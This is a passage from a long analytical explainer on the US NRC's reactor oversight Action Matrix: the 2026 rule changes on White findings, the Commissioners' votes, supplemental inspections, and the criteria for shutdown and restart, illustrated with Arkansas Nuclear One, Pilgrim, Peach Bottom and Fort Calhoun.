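The indicators could also undercut the exemption. If a failure leads to a licensee-identified White finding and also turns an indicator White, the finding is not an input and so cannot be double-counted, but the indicator would presumably still put the plant in Column 2.

### Deviations

The NRC can depart from the response the matrix lists for a column. It calls this an Action Matrix deviation and reserves it for rare cases, such as when the SDP's designers did not anticipate a type of finding and the listed response would give it too much or too little attention. A deviation can strengthen or weaken the response, but it should not change the column, which depends only on the inputs.

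The regional office requests a deviation in a memorandum that describes the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires, the alternative it proposes and its reasons. The director of the headquarters office responsible for reactors must concur, and the Executive Director for Operations must approve. The NRC then informs the Commission and the licensee and publishes the memorandum, unless it contains sensitive security information. The staff must also examine why the deviation was necessary and whether the rules should change.

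This procedure is demanding, and it makes departures from the matrix visible. The NRC can take some extra measures without a deviation. For example, it can widen the supplemental inspection if a licensee isn't taking the action that its column calls for.

When the staff proposed to stop adding up Whites, they offered deviations as a safeguard. If a plant accumulated so many Whites that Column 2 seemed too mild, the NRC could approve a stronger response. That would work, but it reverses the default. Three Whites used to bring the stronger inspection unless someone obtained approval for a weaker one, whereas now a regional office has to justify the stronger inspection and get two senior officials at headquarters to approve it. The NRC's public table would also still show the plant in Column 2, so a reader would have to find the deviation memorandum to learn that the NRC was more worried than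 the column suggests.

### The argument over adding up Whites

The staff proposed the changes to the Commissioners in June 2025, in a paper called SECY-25-0045. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to look for more efficient ways to oversee reactors, and President Trump's executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens.

Their main evidence for ending aggregation was that no plant had moved to Column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015. They also argued that the response to a White finding should match its limited significance, however many others there are. Green findings are already treated this way, so a plant with 20 of them stays in Column 1. Finally, the supplemental inspection for Column 2 already expands when a plant has several Whites, so the NRC would not be ignoring them.

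The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. The NRC raised the threshold from two Whites to three in December 2015, at the start of the period in which no plant crossed it, so the record since then partly reflects a rule that was harder to trigger. From 2023, findings could also close sooner. Some licensees may have worked harder to avoid a third White, knowing what would follow, but it is impossible to tell from the record how many did.

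The same evidence also undermines the staff's argument that the change would free inspectors from the longer Column 3 inspection. If accumulated Whites had not sent any plant to Column 3 for ten years, the old rule had required almost no such inspections, and removing it would free very little inspector time.

The comparison with Green findings is also open to question, because the NRC still adds up Yellows. One Yellow puts a plant in Column 3, and two put it in Column 4. The staff therefore needed a reason to treat Whites like Greens rather than like Yellows, and the size of the risk does not clearly provide one. Suppose three White findings each raise a plant's core damage frequency by 8 in a million per year. Together they add about 24 in a million, well inside the Yellow range. Yet the plant is in Column 2, while a plant with one Yellow finding of 11 in a million is in Column 3.

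The old rule could also err in the other direction. Three White findings of 2 in a million each put a plant in Column 3, even though their total of 6 in a million would be White as a single finding. Adding the figures is a simplification, because failures can make each other worse only when they occur together. Still, a threshold for the combined risk would have matched the staff's stated aim better than either rule. It would not have worked for security or emergency preparedness, where findings have no risk figure to add.

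The staff also acknowledged that a plant with persistent problems might remain in Column 2 longer than it should and would miss the Column 3 inspection. In that inspection, the NRC independently checks whether the plant's safety culture, meaning how its managers and workers treat safety, contributed to the problems. That check may be most useful when a plant has several unrelated White findings, since they could share a cause in the way the company works. The staff suggested that a separate inspection of whether workers feel free to raise concerns could fill the gap, though that is only one part of safety culture.

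The case for crediting licensees for White findings they identify themselves is stronger than the case for ending aggregation, which gives nobody a new reason to find or fix anything. The credit gives licensees a reason to search for faults before the equipment is needed in an emergency. However, the staff noted that licensees already have a duty to identify such problems, and warned that the credit could mask declining performance, reduce the inspection effort and lead to time-consuming disputes over who found what.

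### How the Commissioners voted

According to NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026), three of the five Commissioners disapproved some part of the paper, though not all the same part. Some of the disagreement was over a staff proposal on cross-cutting issues, the programme in which the NRC looks for weaknesses, such as poor human performance, that run through many findings. The staff wanted to label the weakness behind each finding with one of three broad areas instead of one of 23 more specific aspects.

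Wright (2025), the chairman at the time, approved both changes to the treatment of Whites in *SECY-25-0045*. He disapproved only the cross-cutting proposal, which he thought would leave the programme too subjective, and asked the staff to look for objective ways to evaluate safety culture.

*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* opposes both the cross-cutting proposal and the end of aggregation. Crowell drew the opposite conclusion from the staff's main evidence. If no plant had accumulated enough Whites since 2015, he wrote, "the program may be working as intended" and did not need to change. He did approve the credit for licensee-identified Whites.

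In *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, Marzano approved every change except the end of aggregation, which he called premature. He supported the aim of matching the response to the significance of findings. But he pointed out that the new credit might substantially reduce the number of Whites left to aggregate, so three of them might be a good indicator of degraded performance. The staff were also preparing to change how findings are screened, and he wanted to consider the combined effect before ending aggregation.

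The remaining two Commissioners approved the whole paper. One of them, Nieh (2025), argued in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* that the ROP "was not designed to be a predictive program". He expected resident inspectors to notice a decline and raise it with the licensee's managers, and he saw the regular inspections of how licensees find and fix problems as a further check. This is a reasonable description of how inspectors work, but an inspector's concern does not move a plant to another column.

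| Commissioner | Credit for licensee-identified Whites | End of aggregation | Cross-cutting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Approved | Approved | Disapproved |
| Crowell | Approved | Disapproved | Disapproved |
| Marzano | Approved | Not approved | Approved |
| Nieh | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Weaver | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The credit therefore passed unanimously, and the end of aggregation passed three to two. Marzano had the strongest procedural argument. The Commission issued its decision on 26 January 2026, and the staff's paper on new screening rules followed in February. The Commissioners asked for a study of the cumulative effects in March, after they had settled the question Marzano wanted to postpone.

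The two dissenters influenced the text of the decision. The NRC memorandum includes, almost word for word, Crowell's demand that the staff justify any inspection cuts with data and ensure that the remaining inspections catch declines "as early as possible". It also includes Marzano's request for a clear definition of a licensee-identified White finding.

Nieh, who had become chairman by the time of the decision, secured a change that could matter more in the long run. For about ten years, the staff had needed the Commission's approval for major changes to the ROP. After the current round of reforms, they will only have to inform the Commissioners of such changes. The Commissioners recorded their reasons for or against this threshold change, but the staff could make later ones without the Commissioners having to do so.

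## What each column requires and how a plant leaves Column 4

In a higher column, the licensee has to explain its problems more thoroughly, the NRC checks the explanation more closely, and the licensee has to meet a more senior official. If the seized backup pump from the earlier example was out of service for 10 days, the finding is White and the plant goes to Column 2. After 100 days the finding is Yellow and the plant goes to Column 3, and after a year it is Red and the plant goes to Column 4 (assuming in each case that the licensee gets no credit for finding the fault).

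The table follows the NRC rules of May 2026. Routine inspection continues in every column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee's work | Corrects its own problems | Analyses the causes of each White | Also checks whether safety culture contributed | Analyses all the problems together and writes an improvement plan |
| Extra NRC inspection | None | Procedure 95001 | Procedure 95002 | Procedure 95003 |
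| NRC official who meets the licensee | None | Branch chief or division director | Regional administrator | Executive Director for Operations or a deputy |
| Commission | No role | No role | May invite the licensee after three years | Meets the licensee, normally within six months |

In Column 2, the meeting may be just a phone call between the licensee and a branch chief. In Columns 3 and 4, the licensee's senior managers attend, and the meeting should be public unless it concerns security. The NRC officials responsible for those meetings can send someone in their place. A chief executive can leave a White finding to the plant's engineers, but will find it harder to ignore a public meeting with the NRC's top staff official.

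Time plays only a small part in this scheme. Now that the NRC has dropped the rule on repetitive degraded cornerstones, the main consequence of staying in Column 3 is that after three years the Commissioners may, but need not, ask the licensee to come and explain itself.

### The three supplemental inspections

In Column 2, the NRC mostly reviews the licensee's own analysis. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), which took effect on 1 July, sets out the current rules. Inspectors have to challenge parts of the analysis, not just confirm that it exists, but they don't have to repeat it.

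The analysis should identify a root cause, meaning something the licensee can realistically correct and without which the problem would not have happened. For the pump, an analysis that concludes "the bearing seized because it had no oil" stops too early. So does one that concludes "the maintenance procedure was wrong", if the procedure was wrong because nobody with the right knowledge had reviewed it. The NRC warns inspectors about similar mistakes, such as renaming the effect and calling it the cause, or treating a rule violation as a cause. It also warns that licensees overuse retraining and new procedures where changing the equipment might work better.

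Inspectors then check how far the licensee looked beyond the failed part. The "extent of condition" covers the other places where the same fault exists, such as other pumps with dry bearings. The "extent of cause" covers what else the root cause may have affected. If weak reviews let a faulty pump procedure through, they may also have let through faulty procedures for valves or electrical equipment.

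Since May, plants with any number of Whites get a 95001 inspection, but the NRC does not seem to have fully adapted the procedure for plants with three or more. The NRC estimates that the inspection takes 16 to 40 hours for one White issue and 80 to 120 hours for two, but gives no estimate for more. Its instruction to look for a common cause also refers to two White inputs in the same cornerstone. Inspectors can spend longer if they need to, so a plant with four Whites would not necessarily get too little attention.

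A licensee can pass a supplemental inspection before it has finished its repairs. In all three supplemental inspections, NRC staff verify the important corrective actions during the inspection if possible and during later routine inspections if not (NRC, 2022). This is practical because new equipment can take a long time to order and install, but it creates a risk that nobody comes back to check. In 2019, the NRC's inspector general audited how the agency oversees these corrective actions. In response, the NRC changed procedure 95001 in 2020 so that inspectors record enough about each unfinished action to schedule a follow-up.

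In Column 3, NRC inspectors also assess the extent of the problem themselves, which is one of the objectives of the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021). For the pump, they might examine other equipment that the licensee had declared sound. They also look at safety culture. If they conclude that it contributed significantly to the problem and that the licensee missed this, the NRC may ask for an independent safety culture assessment. The assessors must not be responsible for the areas they evaluate, but they can come from another of the company's plants, so this is a fairly weak form of independence.

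Procedure 95003, for Column 4, is a much larger inspection. A team drawn mainly from headquarters and other NRC regions spends about three weeks at the plant. Using outsiders makes sense because the plant's usual inspectors might be reluctant to conclude that they had missed something. According to NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022), the team examines all of any strategic performance area where performance has significantly degraded. For a plant with a Red pump finding, this would include its designs, procedures, equipment, emergency organisation and worker performance.

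The team also looks at how the company is run, including whether managers give enough money and staff to safety, how large the maintenance backlog is, whether the plant's performance goals conflict with the repairs it has promised, and whether employees feel free to raise concerns. The 95003 team has to look for such problems, which a 95001 inspector may come across while reviewing a White finding.

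The NRC budgets 3,000 hours for one of these inspections a year, 75 times its upper estimate for a single White issue. Its estimates for all the subjects a team could cover add up to about 2,300 to 2,900 hours on site, but it does not expect every team to cover them all. The largest items are design and security, at 360 hours each. Assessing safety culture can take a total of 520 hours.

When the NRC changed the matrix in May 2026, it revised procedure 95001 but not 95002 or 95003. The NRC (2026) still listed the 2021 version of 95002 and the 2022 version of 95003 as current on 28 August.

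### What Column 4 makes mandatory

The NRC expects a licensee in Column 4 to analyse the causes of its problems individually and together, write a plan for improving the plant, commission a third-party safety culture assessment and meet the Commission. The assessors cannot belong to the licensee's organisation, so staff borrowed from a sister plant do not qualify. These are expectations rather than legal duties, because the inspection manual contains instructions for NRC staff, not licensees. If a licensee refused, the NRC would have to widen its inspection or use its legal powers.

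The licensee should meet the Commission within six months of entering Column 4 to discuss its plans, though the Commissioners choose the date and can set it later. The 95003 inspection may still be under way at six months, so a licensee that meets on schedule may have little to present beyond its plans.

The NRC has obligations of its own, but most of its strongest measures are optional.

| NRC action in Column 4 | Must the NRC take it? |
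|---|---|
| 95003 inspection | Yes |
| Its own assessment of safety culture | Yes, although the team can rely on a third-party assessment that it has validated |
| Confirmatory action letter (CAL) | Yes, after the 95003 inspection |
| Further supplemental inspections | No, but it must consider them |
| Demand for information | No, but it should consider one |
| Order, including an order to shut down | No, but it should consider one |

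A demand for information requires the licensee to answer questions so that the NRC can decide whether to issue an order. After the 95003 inspection, the Executive Director for Operations, the regional administrator and the director of the headquarters reactor office decide which optional measures to use. They can act earlier if they think it necessary, and the regional office should reconsider each measure whenever it learns something significant about the plant.

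The fixed part of Column 4 therefore guarantees close scrutiny but doesn't restrict what the licensee may do with the reactor. A plant can enter the column, go through every mandatory step and leave again without the NRC ever issuing an order. In the examples that the NRC gives its staff, one Column 4 plant keeps running while another shuts down voluntarily, and both stay in the column. (If a plant is shut down with serious problems, the NRC can also move it to the separate IMC 0350 process.)

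The mandatory CAL comes late because it records what the licensee has promised, and the licensee must first analyse its problems and write a plan, and the NRC must inspect the results. The 95003 team must therefore first determine promptly whether the plant can keep operating, unless another recent inspection has already settled this. The NRC can also sample the plant's work before the licensee finishes its own analysis. In December 2015 the NRC revised the procedure, partly because an independent assessment of the ROP had recommended clearer expectations about timing, so that the agency would decide soon enough whether a plant can keep operating.

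The team also examines the NRC itself. It compares what it found with the plant's earlier findings and indicators to assess whether the ROP detected the decline and led to a proper response.

### How a plant gets out

In Columns 2 and 3, a plant with no other open inputs returns to Column 1 when it passes the supplemental inspection. In Column 4, the NRC may close the findings when the licensee meets the objectives of the 95003 inspection, but the plant stays in the column until the NRC has inspected the actions in the CAL and found that they meet its terms. A plant can therefore remain in Column 4 with no open inputs, and the NRC notes on its public website when this is the case.

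Suppose the licensee with the Red pump finding passes its 95003 inspection in March. It has replaced the bearing and corrected the procedure, and the finding closes. But in the CAL it also promised to clear its maintenance backlog, retrain its supervisors and improve how it reviews procedures. If it needs until the following June to make these changes and show that they work, the plant spends another 15 months in Column 4.

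The NRC's reason is that real improvements at such a plant usually take longer than several quarters. It tells its regional offices to check, among other things, that new events do not reveal similar weaknesses and that the licensee's improvements have lasted. Changes in safety culture can take several years. A licensee can hold training sessions and publish new policies within weeks, but the NRC tells its inspectors not to mistake these for lasting change.

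Two Yellows put a plant in Column 4 automatically, but before it can leave, NRC officials have to judge whether "sustained improvement" has taken place. They take the exit conditions largely from the licensee's own plan, which gives the licensee some influence over them. The NRC tries to limit disputes by making the promised actions "as clear and objective as possible" and checking them on site.

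Once the plant has met the conditions, it moves to the column that matches its open inputs. If it has none, it moves directly from Column 4 to Column 1. The change is less abrupt than it looks, because the NRC may continue some of the oversight it uses in Columns 3 and 4 for up to two years without a deviation from the matrix. During that time, senior officials can attend progress meetings, the region can hold annual public meetings, and inspectors can spend up to 200 more hours at the plant.

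### Arkansas Nuclear One

Entergy operates two reactors at Arkansas Nuclear One, near Russellville. In March 2013, workers were moving the stator, the heavy stationary part of a generator, when it fell, killing one worker. The NRC graded the findings from the accident Yellow. It later also graded failures in the plant's flood protection Yellow, and on 4 March 2015 it moved the plant to Column 4.

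The two problems had little in common physically. One involved a temporary lifting device, and the other involved openings that could have let floodwater into the buildings. The NRC designed procedure 95003 for cases like this, because an inspection of only the lifting equipment would have revealed nothing about the flood barriers, and inspecting either problem alone would not have shown whether the company had a wider problem.

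The NRC issued the CAL on 17 June 2016, more than 15 months after the plant entered the column. The letter's actions came from Entergy's recovery plan. When the NRC announced the letter, its regional administrator said the actions would be "adequate to correct the significant performance deficiencies" once Entergy had carried them out effectively and the NRC had verified them.

The verification took about two more years. A team was still reviewing Entergy's progress in December 2017, according to NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2018). NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 2* (2018) reports that inspectors completed a repeat 95001 inspection at one of the reactors in March 2018. The NRC normally repeats such an inspection when a licensee has not met all of the inspection's objectives, so Entergy was apparently still having trouble with a lesser problem three years after the plant entered Column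 4.

The plant spent more than three years in Column 4. Its site vice president told Arkansas Business that it moved directly to Column 1 in the summer of 2018.

### Pilgrim

Entergy also operated Pilgrim, a single reactor in Massachusetts. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Issues Confirmatory Action Letter for Pilgrim Plant Corrections* (2017) reports that the NRC moved the plant to Column 4 in 2015 after operational failures and unplanned shutdowns dating back to 2013. The NRC finished its special inspection early in 2017 and issued the CAL on 2 August, at least 19 months after the plant entered the column.

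The inspectors then had to check Entergy's promises in five stages. An Entergy spokesman told ExchangeMonitor that by the time two stages remained, the NRC had noted progress in the plant's leadership, its standards and its willingness to make conservative decisions. This suggests that the plant had been weak in these areas, which concern how people ran it rather than its equipment.

| | Arkansas Nuclear One | Pilgrim |
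|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yellow findings on the stator accident and flood protection | White indicators for unplanned scrams and a White finding on relief valves |
| Entered Column 4 | 4 March 2015 | 2015 |
| CAL | 17 June 2016 | 2 August 2017 |
| Left Column 4 | Summer 2018 | Early 2019 |
| Afterwards | Kept operating | Closed permanently on 31 May 2019 |

Pilgrim's inputs were all White. It reached Column 4 under the old rule on repetitive degraded cornerstones because its problems had stayed open for so long. Under the criteria in force since May 2026, the same inputs would put it in Column 2, and it would get a 95001 inspection instead of a 95003 inspection and a CAL. The NRC estimates that a 95001 inspection takes at most 120 hours when there are two White issues. Entergy's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Returned to Normal Regulatory Oversight* reports "thousands of hours" of extra reviews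 and inspections at Pilgrim over two years.

Pilgrim is probably the best single piece of evidence against the decision to stop adding up Whites. The NRC staff argued in 2025 that no plant had reached Column 3 that way since 2015, but Pilgrim's Whites had accumulated earlier. Its colours suggested several modest faults, while the follow-up dealt with how the company led and supervised its workers. One plant can't show how often this happens, but at Pilgrim the rule triggered the stronger inspection automatically. The NRC would now need a deviation to order that inspection.

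Pilgrim is much less useful as evidence that the Column 4 process produces lasting improvement, because Entergy was already planning to close the plant. *Entergy Making Ops Fixes at Pilgrim Plant Even as Shutdown Looms* (ExchangeMonitor, 2018) reports that at a Commission briefing in June 2018, the company's chief nuclear officer told a Commissioner that its likelihood of being ready for closure on time was 10 out of 10. The NRC returned the plant to Column 1 only a few months before it shut down permanently, so nobody could find out whether its performance would have held up for another two years. Entergy did keep working on the improvements when it had little to gain from them commercially.

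### Why the NRC let both plants operate

Column 4 did not require either plant to shut down. Some politicians and residents in Massachusetts thought the NRC should have closed Pilgrim, and the dates lend their objection some support. The NRC had placed both plants in the worst column in which a reactor may operate, yet each ran for more than a year before the agency issued the one letter that the column requires. If a plant takes three years to recover, its neighbours spend that time living beside a plant that the NRC itself considers to have declined significantly.

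A CAL is also only a list of promises, the kind GAO criticised the NRC for accepting in 1997. But the NRC does inspect each promised action and keeps the plant in Column 4 until the agency is satisfied, whereas Salem's managers could replace one failed plan with another without such a consequence. Even so, staying in Column 4 costs a licensee far less than idling a reactor, so a company that can tolerate the publicity and inspections is under limited pressure to hurry.

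The NRC answers that a plant in Column 4 still meets the cornerstone objectives. It reserves the shutdown order in Column 5 for a plant where it no longer has reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public. This explains how the columns differ, but it can't prove that a particular plant belongs in Column 4 rather than Column 5, because the matrix lists "objectives met" for every Column 4 plant before anyone has inspected it.

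A better argument is that the colours describe past faults. By the time the NRC rates a finding Yellow or Red, the licensee has usually repaired the fault, often months earlier. Closing the plant then would not remove the risk that the fault added before it was repaired. The added risk is also limited in most cases. Two Yellow findings, each at the top of the Yellow range, add about 2 in 10,000 to the estimated yearly frequency of core damage if the two faults do not make each other worse. The technical specifications still apply, whatever column the plant is in.

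Like the NRC's defence of its slow grading, this argument is weaker for management problems than for equipment failures. If the pump failed because supervisors tolerated poor work, the same supervisors are still in charge of hundreds of other components after the repair. Analysts cannot calculate that risk the way they calculate the effect of a seized bearing. Inspectors have to judge it on site, so the early check in the 95003 procedure matters more for the safety of continued operation than the CAL does. In its statement about Arkansas Nuclear One, the NRC discussed whether Entergy's actions would eventually correct the problems, but did not explain why the reactors were safe to run until then.

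The NRC may well have been right to let the three reactors run, but the fact that none had a serious accident during those years is little evidence of this, because the record is too short. Together they spent roughly ten reactor-years in Column 4. Even if each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the minimum increase for a Red finding, the chance of no core damage in that period would have been about 99 percent.

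## How the NRC decides that a plant must stop operating

A plant can operate for years in Column 4, as Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim did, but it is not allowed to operate in Column 5. No number of Yellow or Red findings automatically moves a plant into Column 5. Under the NRC rules of May 2026, a plant belongs there if the agency "lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will" protect public health and safety.

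A licensee could fail the test because it lacks the engineers, money or knowledge to run its plant safely, even if it wants to, or because it has all three but still puts off repairs or ignores its own procedures. The NRC doesn't have to show that an accident is likely, only that it no longer has good grounds to trust the licensee. A company that can't explain the condition of its plant may therefore have to shut it down, even if the plant later turns out to be sound.

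The printed matrix also describes Column 5 as an "unacceptable margin to safety". The NRC gives three examples of unacceptable performance but no figure for the margin.

### The NRC's examples of unacceptable performance

One example is a plant with multiple escalated violations of its licence, technical specifications, NRC regulations or NRC orders. The NRC calls a violation "escalated" when it is serious enough to bring stronger enforcement measures. Violating an order is especially damaging because a licensee that disobeys a legal command gives the NRC little reason to rely on its voluntary promises in a CAL. The NRC does not specify how many violations it takes, or over what period.

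Another is a loss of confidence in the licensee's ability to keep the plant within its design basis, meaning the conditions that the plant must withstand and the functions that its equipment must perform in them. For example, the cooling pumps might have to keep working during a flood of a certain height. The NRC has in mind several safety-significant cases in which the plant was found to be outside its design basis, whether because of unsuitable modifications, missing design information, poor control over what equipment is installed, or a corrective action programme that doesn't work.

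Suppose the licensee is repairing the seized pump from the earlier example and discovers that the pump's motor is not the one in the plant's drawings, and nobody can find the calculation showing that the motor is powerful enough. The NRC would grade this as one more problem. If inspectors then found similar discrepancies in several other safety systems, they could no longer trust the drawings and calculations for equipment they had not checked. The colours would also become less reliable, because the risk models used to assign them largely assume that the plant matches its design.

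The remaining example is a pattern in which the licensee's managers fail to address significant problems well enough to prevent them from recurring. This closely resembles Salem in the 1990s. In the pump case, the licensee might promise to review its maintenance procedures better, have a valve fail a year later because nobody had reviewed the procedure for that either, and then make the same promise again. Each failure might be only White or Yellow, so the colours alone would not show that the licensee had failed to keep its promise.

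The NRC expects, but does not require, a plant to enter Column 4 and complete the 95003 inspection before the agency considers Column 5. This sequence makes sense for a pattern of management failure, because inspectors need time to see whether the licensee's corrections last. It makes less sense for a licensee that has just disobeyed an order.

The NRC does not make entirely clear how much weight the examples carry. In defining Column 5, it writes that unacceptable performance "may include" them, so officials could close a plant for another reason, or let one run even though it resembles an example. Later in the same document, the NRC calls the examples criteria and puts a hypothetical plant in Column 5 because it meets one of them. Taken literally, the later passage would close any plant with multiple escalated violations, which could include many plants in Column 4, so the NRC probably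 intended the looser reading.

### A judgement with a mandatory result

In Columns 2 to 4, the colours determine the plant's column, and officials have some choice about how to respond. For Column 5, officials have to judge whether the plant belongs there, but if they conclude that its performance is unacceptable, the NRC must issue a shutdown order and cannot settle for another inspection or a new set of promises.

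This rule limits the NRC only after it concludes that a plant's performance is unacceptable. An official who doesn't want to close the plant can avoid the order by not reaching that conclusion. The rule might even encourage this, because a shutdown is so expensive for the licensee. There is no direct evidence that officials have held back for this reason, but GAO found in 1997 that the NRC was reluctant to order shutdowns even when no rule limited its discretion.

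The NRC's annual assessment letter to a Column 4 plant should record whether the agency has decided to move the plant to Column 5, so that officials keep considering the move. The rules for Column 5 do not specify who makes that decision, but it would presumably fall to the three officials who choose the optional measures in Column 4.

The NRC can order a plant to shut down without placing it in Column 5, because a shutdown order is also one of the optional measures in Column 4. The NRC's power to issue orders comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The agency states in its rules for the matrix that they do not restrict any action it needs to take under that Act.

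Once a plant is in Column 5, the licensee must commission a third-party assessment of its safety culture, and the NRC checks that assessment or supplements it with its own. The Commissioners meet the licensee's senior managers to discuss what must happen before the reactor can restart.

### Plants A to E

To help its staff tell these situations apart, the NRC describes five hypothetical plants that have entered Column 4.

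| Plant | What happens to the reactor | Main NRC document | Is performance unacceptable? | Oversight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps running | CAL | No | Column 4 |
| B | Licensee shuts it down | CAL | No | Column 4 |
| C | Licensee shuts it down | CAL | No | IMC 0350 process |
| D | Licensee shuts it down | Shutdown order | Yes | IMC 0350 process |
| E | NRC orders the running reactor to stop | Shutdown order | Yes | IMC 0350 process |

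The NRC stops a running reactor only at Plant E. The owners of Plants B, C and D have already stopped theirs, so the NRC only has to decide how closely to supervise the shutdown and who controls the restart.

The reactor at Plant D is already not running, so the order's purpose is to prevent the licensee from deciding on its own to restart it, as in similar cases before the ROP. At Plant C, the NRC has only the licensee's promises in a CAL, but the licensee has good reason to keep them because the NRC could respond to a breach with an order.

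Plants B and C differ even less. Both have shut down voluntarily and have a CAL, but NRC managers have decided to put only Plant C under the separate process for plants that are shut down with serious problems.

### Peach Bottom

In 1987, before the Action Matrix existed, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. This is the real counterpart of Plant E, and the only such order GAO counted.

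The order was a response to how people behaved, and the plant's equipment could have been in perfect condition. It would be hard to express such a problem as an increase in core damage frequency, because an analyst would have to estimate how often the operators slept, how many slept at once, and how quickly they would wake and respond to an alarm. The words "can or will" cover the problem more directly, since operators who know how to control a reactor but sleep through their shift are able to protect the public but are not doing so.

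The same discovery today would probably reach senior officials long before it affected the plant's column. Grading a finding can take most of a year, and if the NRC treated the conduct as a wilful violation, traditional enforcement would not by itself move the plant to another column. The plant could therefore still be in Column 1 when the NRC ordered it to shut down. This is a good reason for the NRC not to require a plant to reach Column 4 before ordering a shutdown.

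Peach Bottom also shows that the NRC could stop a reactor without going through a series of escalating steps. In the 1990s it found Salem and Millstone much harder to deal with, although the faults there were numerous and well documented. One order is too little to establish a pattern, but sleeping operators are easy to recognise as unacceptable, whereas officials can disagree about which fault in a long run of moderate ones should have led to a shutdown. The third example in the Column 5 rules covers such a run, but it does not specify the point at which the plant must stop operating.

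### How a plant enters the IMC 0350 process

NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition Due to Significant Performance* (2023) contains the rules for plants such as C, D and E. The NRC still listed this version as current on 28 August 2026. A plant can enter the process if it meets these conditions:

- It is in Column 4 or 5, or it has had a significant operational event, such as an accident that could have endangered the public.
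- It has shut down, or the licensee has committed itself to shutting it down, to address the problems.
- A CAL or an order is keeping it shut.
- NRC managers decide to use the process.

The rules send every plant in Column 5 to this process, so the last decision is a formality for those plants. For other plants, the regional administrator decides with the agreement of the head of the headquarters reactor office. They consider how thoroughly the licensee has investigated its problems, how much it still has to find out and how long the shutdown will last. A licensee that already understands what went wrong and has a suitable plan may stay under ordinary oversight, which is the difference between Plant B and Plant C.

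Although the NRC did not revise these rules, the changes of May 2026 reduced the ways a plant can enter the process. White inputs alone can no longer put a plant in Column 4. A plant with many of them can now enter the process only if it has a significant event or if the NRC judges its performance unacceptable.

The process also takes a lot of staff. The NRC expects one such plant to affect the work of all four of its regions and warns managers not to let inspections elsewhere suffer. It tells inspectors at the licensee's other plants to watch for unreliable equipment, in case the company has moved money from those plants to repair the closed one.

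### The restart checklist

The regional administrator appoints a panel to oversee the plant. It typically has about nine members, including the plant's senior resident inspector, with a chair from the region and a vice chair from headquarters. The panel reviews the plant's last four quarters of operation and draws up a restart checklist, which the regional administrator approves. For each problem, the checklist records the cause, the repair, who is responsible and which inspection confirmed the result.

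The panel can add a problem to the list if it has a significance of White or higher, involves a cited violation, or shows that the licensee cannot run the plant as designed. The panel can also add any issue that leaves the NRC without assurance that the licensee "can or will" operate without undue risk, a criterion that closely follows the Column 5 test. The problem does not have to be connected to the reason for the shutdown.

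A White finding can therefore help keep a reactor closed, but no number of White findings would force a running reactor to close. GAO noticed the same imbalance at Salem, and the NRC has since written it into its rules.

There is a reasonable case for it. A reactor enters this process only after serious trouble, so the NRC has less reason to trust its owner than the owner of a plant with an otherwise good record. Repairing one more fault also costs much less when the reactor is already idle. However, the second argument is about money, and a given fault is no less risky at a running plant. The panel can leave a White, Yellow or Red problem off the list, as long as it records why.

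When the licensee finishes its work, inspectors check whether the plant is ready, and the panel holds a public meeting near the site. The panel then recommends in writing whether the reactor should restart. The regional administrator makes the decision, with the agreement of the head of the headquarters reactor office and a deputy of the Executive Director for Operations. If the NRC closed the plant by order, which binds the licensee, the Executive Director or the Commissioners may also have to approve the restart.

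The panel normally stays in place for one or two quarters after the restart. The plant then returns to the ordinary matrix on much the same terms as a plant leaving Column 4.

### Fort Calhoun

The Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska entered this process in 2011 and restarted in 2013. It had been in cold shutdown since 9 April 2011, according to *Fort Calhoun Station Integrated Performance Improvement Plan Rev. 3*, a letter from its owner, the Omaha Public Power District. The utility had shut the reactor down to refuel it, so the NRC never had to decide whether to stop it.

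A contactor, an electrical switch in the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency, had already failed at the plant in June 2010. The NRC first proposed to grade this failure Yellow but settled on White, according to its *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation*. The agency had also issued a Yellow finding on flood protection in 2010, according to *Fort Calhoun Restart Checklist*, a post in which SmallTownNuke summarises the NRC's list for a forum of nuclear workers.

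On 7 June 2011, during the refuelling shutdown, a fire at the plant led to a loss of power to six of the nine 480-volt buses that distribute electricity to safety equipment. The operators declared an alert, and the NRC later issued a Red finding. That summer, record flooding on the Missouri River extended the shutdown. If the forum post has the date right, inspectors had found the weakness in the plant's flood protection a year before the flood.

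On 2 September, the NRC (2011) issued a CAL listing what OPPD had agreed to do before restarting the reactor. OPPD's *Integrated Report to Support Restart of Fort Calhoun Station* says these commitments came from the company's flood recovery plan. The NRC then identified more problems, and on 13 December it moved the plant to the IMC 0350 process. The NRC's slides, *Fort Calhoun Station Public Meeting* (2012), give the plant's performance as the reason for the move.

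The NRC kept adding to the list of required work. In June 2012 it updated the CAL and attached a restart checklist that covered every main subject of a 95003 inspection, according to the NRC letter to OPPD. According to SmallTownNuke's summary, a later version of the checklist included the plant's safety culture and the strength of structures inside the containment building, as well as the flood, fire and contactor findings. In February 2013 the NRC added three more actions, one of them on failures of safety systems (NRC, 2013).

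The NRC allowed the restart on 17 December 2013, more than 32 months after the shutdown began. The NRC (2013) attributed the long closure first to the flood and then to concerns about the plant's equipment, programmes and processes. It closed the old CAL the same day and issued a new one for the remaining work, according to the NRC list of documents for the plant. OPPD was already decommissioning the plant when the NRC closed the last of the new letter's commitments, as *Closure of Confirmatory Action Letter Commitments* shows.

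Fort Calhoun most resembles Plant C, except that its owner had stopped the reactor for an ordinary refuelling. The NRC kept the plant closed for more than two years through a series of letters, and used the IMC 0350 process instead of declaring the plant's performance unacceptable. This was possible because the company cooperated. An owner that wanted to restart quickly could have forced the NRC to either order the plant to stay closed or let it restart.

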